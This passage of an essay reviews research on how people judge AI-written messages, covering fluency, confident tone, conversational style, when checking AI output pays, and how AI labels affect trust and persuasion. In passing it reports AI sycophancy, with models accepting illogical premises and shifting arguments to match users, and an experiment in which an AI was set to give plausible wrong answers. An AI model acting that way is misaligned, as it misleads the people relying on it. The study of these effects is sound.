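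This may partly explain why a conversation persuaded more people than a single line did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Length can help an argument persuade people who are unable to assess it. Steyvers and colleagues take the length effect as a sign that people processed the explanations shallowly, which brings this view close to the view that people stop checking. Their experiment can't show whether a long answer also discourages people from looking elsewhere, because those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

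### Confident tone

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. An explanation could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". With all three models, each step up made people considerably more confident in the answer. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the questions can't account for the difference.

People should be more confident in an adviser who sounds sure, provided that the adviser sounds less sure when the answer is doubtful. The models' usual explanations didn't show when an answer was doubtful. To see what would happen if they did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the tone matched the model's internal confidence, hesitant when it was low and assured when it was high. People's discrimination scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for every model, from 0.264 to 0.150 for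 GPT-3.5.

This was a reanalysis of ratings the researchers had already collected, and they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data. Other cut-offs gave smaller improvements. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could now see when the model was probably wrong, but they still didn't know the right answer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models don't hedge more by themselves. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers, the training may favour convincing explanations. Alternatively, a model that has produced an answer may then generate whatever text best fits it, much as people come to think better of an option after choosing it. The experiments did not test either conjecture.

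### Conversational manner and agreement

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people are more likely to believe false health information from a chatbot that sounds conversational. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt from a list and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational reply found it more credible.

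Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgments. A chatbot that converses well seems less like a machine, so people apply the rule less. Sundar adds that the chatbot's replies fit the question so closely that they seem tailored to the person asking. This effect differs from fluency because the reader judges the speaker as well as the sentences.

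One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao found it worrying that people trusted even this claim more when a very conversational AI made it. McVerry gives no figures for the increase, so some participants may only have gone from firmly disbelieving the claim to disbelieving it slightly less. Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner would also help people accept true advice they might otherwise dismiss.

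Liao and Sundar also tested a verification tool that let people see whether evidence supported the chatbot's reply. Some participants had to click on it before they could continue. Others could choose whether to click, and nearly half did. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth had no help. Trust fell only among people who clicked on the tool, and the icon alone did not reduce it.

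That share is higher than one would expect if an AI's answer simply ended people's interest in checking, though checking here took only one click. Those who clicked may have been more doubtful from the start. The tool's effect is also easier to explain than that of a general warning, since anyone who learns that a claim lacks evidence has a reason to stop believing it.

An AI message could also mislead by agreeing with the reader. As examples of sycophancy, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models accepted illogical premises and changed their arguments to match a user's opinion. Agreement normally counts as evidence because the other person might have disagreed. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user 95% of the time when the user is right and 80% of the time when the user is wrong. A user who was 60% sure beforehand should then be about 64% sure after it agrees. If the user mistakes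 it for an independent adviser who would agree only 20% of the time when the user is wrong, the same reply will make them about 88% sure.

Something like this may have happened with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, when the chatbot confirmed a mistake that someone had already made.

### Two studies of medical advice

In one study, readers of medical advice seemed to trust inaccurate answers about as much as a doctor's, but in another they seemed to recognize most of the inaccurate ones.

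In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than today's chatbots. Four physicians assessed its answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then recruited 300 people for three experiments. Each person read ten answers drawn from 30 by doctors and 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate ones by GPT-3.

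In the first experiment, people tried to tell which answers came from AI and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing where they came from.

| Rating | Doctors | GPT-3, accurate | GPT-3, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
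| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

*Figures from Shekar and colleagues. All ratings except the first are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.*

The inaccurate answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. One would expect that difference if wording explains the result. HealthTap's doctors often wrote in a hurry. One reply, about how a football player should tape his fingers, rambles and is full of typing errors, while GPT-3's is tidy. The researchers found no significant difference in length or in a standard readability score, but such scores depend on the length of words and sentences, not on typing errors.

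It is less clear that people were wrong to trust the low-accuracy answers. An answer fell into this group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than false. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The title's claim that people "over trust" the AI therefore rests partly on ratings that may have been too harsh.

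In *"But it sounded confident"*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. The replies differed in accuracy, tone and whether they carried a disclaimer. Accuracy mattered most, with inaccurate advice lowering trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Depending on the reply, 62% to 87% of people agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate one was.

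Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Tone also made little difference, but Denecke and Gabarron's participants hardly noticed it, so this result may not contradict Steyvers and colleagues. Participants thought accurate replies sounded more confident than inaccurate ones, whatever the intended tone. On a seven-point scale, their ratings averaged 5.4 for accurate replies meant to sound confident and 5.3 for accurate replies meant to sound tentative. The averages for inaccurate replies were 4.0 and 4.1.

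One of the supposedly tentative replies told the person with the headache, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." This is a much weaker warning than "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", which Steyvers and colleagues used. Some participants said that words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence. The study is therefore only weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, though it better supports the narrower claim that most readers don't notice a mild hedge.

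The two medical studies may differ on accuracy because the errors were not equally easy to detect. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the fewest people accepted the reply that "Heartburn is never dangerous" and should be ignored. Most adults can reject that without medical training. Three times as many people accepted the reply about eye strain, which is at least a possible cause of a headache. Many of GPT-3's inaccurate answers must have been even harder to detect, if physicians weren't sure how to judge them.

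Denecke and Gabarron's participants probably had another advantage. They all saw the replies in the same order, and the researchers' numbering suggests that each inaccurate reply followed an accurate one about the same complaint. Someone who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack had good reason to doubt a reply that treated it as less serious. Few chatbot users see the correct advice first. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without a clinician, and may have chosen errors that were obvious to non-doctors.

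Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, give more direct evidence that readers respond to content when they can assess it. They showed 306 people English texts that an AI tool had supposedly translated into Chinese and back. Some people saw an especially readable version, and others saw one that kept more of the original content. Both groups could see the original on the screen. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the two versions scored almost the same, even though the easier one had lost far more of the original.

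So people penalised lost content only when they could follow the original. The easier version of the *Meditations* didn't score higher, which suggests that ease of reading isn't a powerful cue. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected ratings of the two versions at different times rather than assigning people to them at random.

Wording probably matters more when readers can't detect an error, but it can also matter when they can. The claim about ginger and chemotherapy was easy to reject, yet a conversational manner still made such claims more credible. Readers may judge a reply by both its content and its manner, which would give a friendly chatbot some credibility even when its claims are nonsense. If newer chatbots make fewer obvious errors, a larger share of their remaining errors will be ones that readers can judge only by manner.

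### Changing fluency alone

None of these studies varied the fluency of AI text while keeping its content the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the polish constant and changed the facts, while Huschens and colleagues compared texts by different authors. Mao and colleagues changed both the wording and the content. The bare replies in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment come closest, since adding one word to "I am sure that the answer is [A]" reverses its meaning. But this changes the tone, and both versions are equally easy to read.

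Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, also refer to a "fluency trap". They collected 918 judgments of news items written by people and by several AI models, and GPT-4's items seemed the most human. However, they didn't measure how fluent the items were, and participants found AI-written items about as legitimate as human-written ones. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and call for experiments that change features of the text while holding the content constant.

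Such an experiment could give readers the same true and false claims in polished or clumsy prose, without telling them who wrote it. The result would be hard to interpret, because clumsy prose suggests a careless writer, whom readers may reasonably trust less. Changing only the colour or the font avoids that problem, but changes of that kind made no difference in Aktepe and Heck's studies.

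## The view that following AI is usually a sensible saving of effort

It can be sensible to follow an answer that turns out to be wrong. Hardly anyone checks a train time against a second timetable, and occasionally someone misses a train as a result. On this view, most reliance on AI is similar. The answers are usually right, checking them takes time, and a person who checked every one would gain little from asking. People who seem to have stopped thinking, or to have been misled by fluent prose, may have judged that checking wasn't worth the effort.

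Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on tasks from people's jobs, it wrote that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that if an expert reviewed every GPT-5 output, the reviewing time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if nothing needed redoing. With redoing included, OpenAI's paper puts the speedup at between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

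### When checking pays

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance that the answer is wrong (p), the chance that a check finds the error (d), the loss from acting on the error (L) and the cost of the check (c). Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong figure in a report would take 200 minutes to put right, and a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes, which is more than the five minutes it takes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only 3.2 minutes and isn't worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of just over 3%.

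At the 2% rate, someone who checked 100 answers would spend 500 minutes to avoid 320 minutes of trouble. Someone who checked none would act on about two wrong answers, and an experimenter who looked only at those two would conclude that this person followed AI blindly.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, makes the same point with a mathematical model. Suppose an AI's answers are correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, and a user who knows this does best on average by accepting every answer. That user still has an over-reliance score of 0.15, counting a partly correct answer as half an error.

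The formula leaves out what happens after a check. Finding an error helps only if the person can fix it, so Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, subtract the work of redoing the task and allow for the chance that the person also gets it wrong. A check can also do harm, because people sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) experiment, concern about their image made participants follow AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

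People can also choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo works out how long a check should last if finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600. Each further minute has roughly a one-in-five chance of exposing any remaining error, which saves 590 minutes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about four if it is wrong 2% of the time.

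The finished work is equally reliable in both cases. A better AI saves this person time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. This prediction applies to someone who knows the AI's error rate and checks for exactly the right length of time, which few people could do.

### Making checks easier or harder

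If people weigh effort in this way, they should catch more errors when checking becomes easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers blamed biases that people can't easily overcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the explanations had taken as much effort as doing the task.

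Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze with four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and took a lot of effort to solve alone. A written list of directions ("left, left, up, right") did not help, since following it through the maze was tedious. When the researchers made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

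The result with the blue line is weak evidence that people weigh costs and benefits. With the line, people don't have to do the checking themselves, so the result shows only that they reject an answer once they can see that it is wrong. The final study gives stronger evidence. Participants chose between solving mazes for full pay with only a suggested exit and for less pay with an explanation as well. They gave up more pay for a highlighted route than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in easy ones, so they were weighing the effort they saved against money.

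A chatbot's explanation usually takes time to read and check, and a wrong answer may come with a plausible argument that has no obvious error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people use AI to complete a task. Links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

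Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. Participants checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each shown with a figure attributed to an AI, and decided whether the figure was right. Half also had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

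The extra work of typing a figure made people more inclined to agree with the AI, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. On this task, agreeing more often did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 68% for people who had to type a figure and 66% for those who did not. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

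It is also unclear whether people were avoiding the effort of looking for errors or of reporting them. Having to type a number adds work only to the reporting. The requirement may also have discouraged people who had only a vague suspicion, since they needed to know the right figure to enter it.

The chance of finding an error varied widely in Beck and colleagues' study. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If d is 0.31 in the earlier example, a check prevents a loss of only 3.1 minutes even when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Checking is therefore least worthwhile for the errors that are hardest to find, and someone who follows the rule will let most of them through.

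### Learning how often the AI is wrong

The rule also implies that people should rely on an AI less after seeing it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid exactly what this chance was worth to them.

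The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people bid less as failures increased, but the drop was much smaller than the evidence justified. They undervalued the tool in all three cases, most of all when it had been most reliable, which is the opposite of over-trust. They may have doubted their own ability to use it, since they had to write the instructions themselves, or they may have disliked the risk of losing money.

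Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less after failures on simple diagrams, which are more surprising, than after failures on complex ones. The average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have responded more to how often the tool failed than to how foolish the failures looked. But these averages can't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, which would have been the most useful lesson for them to draw.

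In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others, yet both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure on its own. Some may not have noticed the early errors, and so had no reason to change their estimate of p.

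In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Pierri and colleagues measured what people gain and lose by following AI. Their 917 participants answered questions about short news and history videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI with access to the videos. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the AI to give plausible wrong answers in the last round. The table shows the results for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes.

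| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 17% |

*Share of questions answered correctly, calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.*

With the helpful AI, people who skipped the relevant part of the video did about as well as people without AI who had watched it. The AI also cut the time spent on longer videos by about 25%. These benefits are large, and an occasional failure would not erase them. If one answer in twenty had come from the deceptive version, accuracy among those who skipped that part would have fallen from 85% to about 82%. However, people chose for themselves whether to watch, so those who skipped may differ in other ways from those who watched.

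The people misled by the deceptive AI had a reason to trust it, because it had been helpful for two rounds. Møller and colleagues say that their results reflect this earlier experience. Some people noticed the change. With the shorter videos, people who met the deceptive AI asked it and then checked the video on 15.7% of questions, compared with 7.9% in the group that didn't meet it. But most did not check, and even with an honest AI, people may become less likely to notice an error with experience. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions that people answered by asking the AI without watching the video rose by 15 to 17 percentage points.

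### When people misjudge the chance of an error

Someone can apply the rule correctly and still over-trust AI, because the rule depends on their own estimate of how often the AI is wrong. In the example with the report, suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time but the reader believes it is wrong 2% of the time. They skip the check and lose an average of three minutes per answer, or 27 minutes if the AI is actually wrong 20% of the time.

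Underestimating an AI's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a person who believes that the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will spend about 12 minutes less on each task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. Both estimates assume that the person still does some checking. Lijo also ran an experiment in which AI systems, not people, reviewed drafts. When told that a draft's author made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate.

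There are good reasons to think people often underestimate how likely AI is to be wrong. Length and a confident tone make answers seem more likely to be right than they are. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. The researchers had asked about their views a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced the views they reported.

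A low estimate of the AI's error rate can also persist when it is wrong. In Biswas's model, users learn whether an answer is correct only when they verify it, and an unchecked answer tends to leave a good impression whether or not it is correct. People who think errors are rare seldom check, so they seldom find the errors that would change their minds.

A short run of good answers also doesn't justify skipping checks. Lijo uses a standard statistical formula to calculate how many error-free answers a person would need to see first. For the break-even error rate of about 3% in the earlier example, the formula gives 95 answers in a row, all thoroughly checked. The six questions in Møller and colleagues' first two rounds are far too few, because six correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%.

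A defender of the rule can reply that it needs only a small correction. A check may reveal an error, but it also improves the person's estimate of p, which helps with every later decision. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should check an AI during a multi-step task, similarly concludes that as errors become rarer, the main value of checking shifts from catching them to keeping the user's trust accurate. It can therefore make sense to check a few answers even when no single check seems worth the effort.

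This is good advice, but it supports the rule more as a guide to what people should do than as a description of what they do. A harder problem is that the rule needs an estimate of the chance of error for each answer. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other ten, on a more difficult subject, each have a 30% chance. The average is 3.9%, so a person who knows only the average should check all 100, for a net saving of 124 minutes. A person who knows which ten are risky can check only those and save 430 minutes. Steyvers and colleagues found that people can have roughly the right level of trust in a model overall and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

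### When someone else bears the loss

A decision can be sensible for the person who makes it and bad for others. Whoever left the invented West Ham match unchecked saved a few minutes, but the error harmed Maccabi's supporters. Huang and colleagues model this by assuming that an employer loses more from a mistake than the worker does. In the model, workers therefore check less than their employer would like, even if they know exactly how reliable the AI is.

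In the model, a better AI can make the work worse. Someone who is bad at spotting errors may do a task alone while the AI is poor, then hand it over without checking once the AI improves, even though they would still be more accurate than the AI. Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how the model can be applied. The clinician took about a third less time per case with AI but fully matched the experts' diagnosis in 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 when working alone. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that AI made the clinician less accurate, but a busy worker might accept a small loss of accuracy to save that much time, even if a patient might not.

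In laboratory experiments, by contrast, nobody often loses much from a mistake. If L is close to zero, checking is never worth the effort under the rule, however easy it is. This could explain why Skitka's students didn't always glance at the next gauge, and why many people accept a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle that they could check with one addition. Larger rewards reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, though a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

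### Confidence without checking

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people were far more confident about details in films when they had AI. Saving effort doesn't by itself explain this increase, because someone who skips a check to save time learns nothing from skipping it.

One reply is that people are confident because they expect the AI to be accurate. Someone who can't remember a character's pet, but thinks a chatbot gets three out of four such questions right, should be about 75% confident in its answer. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on people's belief about the AI's accuracy, which was badly wrong for those questions. Wanting to save effort can explain only why they didn't discover that.

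AI doesn't always raise confidence. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, people rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful AI, a deceptive one or none. Those without AI who skipped the relevant part of a longer video got half the questions right, but were only slightly less confident than those who had watched it.

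## The view that people distrust AI messages, and whether distrust protects them

Many people say they distrust AI, and in experiments they often rate a message lower once they learn that AI wrote it. On this view, people usually err by trusting AI messages too little. A patient who ignores a chatbot's good advice may be harmed as much as one who follows its bad advice. Ignoring good advice is harder to notice as a mistake, because nobody sees how the patient would have fared by following it.

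Opinion polls give the view some support. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center poll in which American adults had an overwhelmingly negative view of AI, although they were using it more than ever. Some of the experiments on over-reliance also found signs of too little trust. Skitka's student participants thought their aid was less reliable than it was, and Anthis and colleagues' participants bid less for an AI tool than its record justified. Clinicians do not use most of the replies that AI drafts for them.

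Young British investors seem more trusting. According to Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 56% of people aged 18 to 40 who own or are considering investments trust AI tools. Fewer trust TV and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%). These figures compare AI with the media, so the same people may still prefer a human adviser to a chatbot.

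### Algorithm aversion and the value of effort

"Algorithm aversion" is a preference for human judgment over a machine's. The term became common after a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso uses the term more broadly, for any preference for human advisers over AI ones. The broader sense is the relevant one for AI labels, because a reader who sees one message marked as AI-written hasn't watched the AI fail.

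People also judge things by the effort behind them. In experiments that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2004, people rated a poem higher when they believed the poet had spent longer on it. AI makes writing almost effortless, so readers who judge this way will think less of AI messages. This is a poor way to judge factual text, because the right dose of a medicine is the same however long the sentence took to write. It is more reasonable for a thank-you note, which is worth something partly because the sender took the trouble to write it.

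### The same text under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by showing everyone the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this in two experiments with 2,280 people, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Participants read four short online exchanges, each a health question and its answer, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a physician had checked them. But the researchers told a third of the participants that a physician had written them, a third that an AI chatbot had, and the rest that a physician and AI had worked together.

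In the first experiment, people rated answers labelled as AI 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than answers labelled as a physician's. These differences are small. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one shown the physician label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time. Readers found the answers equally easy to understand under every label, so the AI label didn't lower every rating. Answers credited to AI and a physician together scored as low as those credited to AI alone. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find medical AI dehumanising, or may expect it to overlook what is particular about them.

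The second experiment, with a representative British sample, also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. They were less willing when they believed AI was involved. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About the same share did so in the AI group (18.5%) as in the physician group (19.3%). Saving a link may show only curiosity, but it is the study's only measure of what people did rather than what they said.

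In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 Americans read health advice from a human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, they rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The researchers also varied whether the advice fitted common expectations. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care. The details of the case made a heart attack unlikely, so the surprising but accurate advice was to treat acid reflux.

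Across the scenarios, surprising advice scored 3.12 on average and expected advice 3.46, a gap about as large as the one between the nurse and the AI. The gap grew to 0.48 points for chest discomfort, where rejecting good advice could matter more. Whether the advice came from the nurse or the AI made no clear difference to how much people marked it down for being surprising.

People trusted the AI sources less than the nurse, but they rated both AI sources above the midpoint of the scale for competence, which doesn't suggest distrust. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not hold for ChatGPT.

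In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling news headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done the whole job without supervision, so the label can mislead people about a text that a journalist wrote with only a little help. Most readers had little experience of chatbots at the time, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

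### Thanks, apologies, brags and blame

When people read a message from a friend, they learn something about the friend as well as the subject. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested two accounts of how an AI label changes what readers infer about the sender. Readers might take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or they might treat the message as weaker evidence about the sender, whether it suggests warmth or coldness. If the second account is right, the label should make an apology seem less warm, but it shouldn't make a boast or an accusation seem colder.

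In their first experiment, 119 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the reader. For some, a note said that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person (w) and a cold person (c) would be to write like that. The researchers then calculated

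w / (w + c)

A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. If the ratings behave like probabilities and the reader knew nothing about John beforehand, the score is the probability that he is warm. With the label, the apology's average score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and the accusation's rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the smaller change could have been chance.

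The second experiment added thanks and boasts, and asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly.

| Message | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

*Average ratings on a seven-point scale, from Khadpe and colleagues. Only the differences for thanks and apologies are statistically significant.*

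As predicted, the penalty did not apply to boasts and blame. The small increases for these messages could easily be chance with about 35 people in each group, so they don't show that AI makes an unkind message look kinder. The label also lowered ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average, with no clear difference between types of message. So readers did hold the use of AI against him, but as a sign of lower ability rather than worse character. About half of the reasons they gave for his using it were that he needed help finding the words, and very few concerned a lack of regard for the reader.

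It is reasonable to discount a labelled apology in this way, because someone who writes an apology without help has shown more warmth than someone who accepts a chatbot's suggestion. Readers are more likely to be mistaken when there is no label. ChatGPT wrote all of these messages, including the ones readers took to be John's own, and a real sender who didn't disclose using it would get credit for warmth that the words didn't demonstrate.

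This gives people a reason not to admit using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments, on tasks ranging from writing to analysis and art, in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that said nothing. But they lost less trust than those whose use of AI was exposed by someone else, so staying silent makes sense only for those who expect not to be found out.

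### Whether labels make arguments less persuasive

A lower rating protects readers only if it changes what they believe or do. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. The researchers picked subjects on which few people hold firm views: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

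Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people given the AI label and 89.3% of those given the human label believed the label they saw. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points more than with no label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label is more relevant to policy, because a law requiring labels on AI text would usually leave human writing unlabeled.

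The average rise may overstate the message's effect. Every group read a message, so we can't tell how much support would have risen just because the researchers asked twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between labels, since all three groups answered the same questions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites a large study in which an AI-written message moved views by about 6 points compared with a control group.

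The experiment also can't rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label against no label runs from a reduction of 1.73 points to an increase of 1.96. A label might therefore remove a little under a fifth of the message's influence, but is very unlikely to remove most of it. Against the human label, the reduction could be as large as 2.89 points. Excluding people who hadn't believed their label increased the estimated reduction to 1.82 points, which was close to statistically significant.

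We can roughly compare this with the penalty for medical advice. The published margin of error implies that the standard deviation of people's changes in support was about 16 points. If the AI label had weakened persuasion by as many standard deviations as it lowered reliability ratings in Reis and colleagues' study, the difference from the human label would have been about 4.6 points, well outside the range consistent with the experiment's results. The label seems to have affected people's views on these policies less than their ratings of medical advice.

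But Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate the message was, and the label made no significant difference to those ratings either. Their experiment therefore does not show people rating a message lower and believing it anyway. A 2024 study by Aydin and Malle, cited by Khadpe and colleagues, comes closer to showing this, since people rated an AI source as less trustworthy than a human one but found its arguments just as persuasive.

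Noels and colleagues also cite contrary work by Teigen and colleagues, which shows that a label can reduce the effect of AI-written political arguments. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. Political party, education, experience with AI and knowledge of the subject made no such difference. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that the AI label's negative effect might be larger for personal stories than for the evidence-based arguments they used, because a personal story from an AI is hardly believable.

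### Advice about money

Financial advice is a harder test because people can lose money by following it. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional decision about an investment, with real winnings and losses depending on the result. A randomly assigned adviser, human or AI, gave a recommendation, and participants could then change the amount they invested.

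Researchers often measure the influence of such advice by how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (recommended amount − first amount)

Someone who plans to invest £40, sees a recommendation of £80 and settles on £60 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. Musso and Kappes also compared first and final decisions, and AI and human advice influenced people about equally in all three experiments. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

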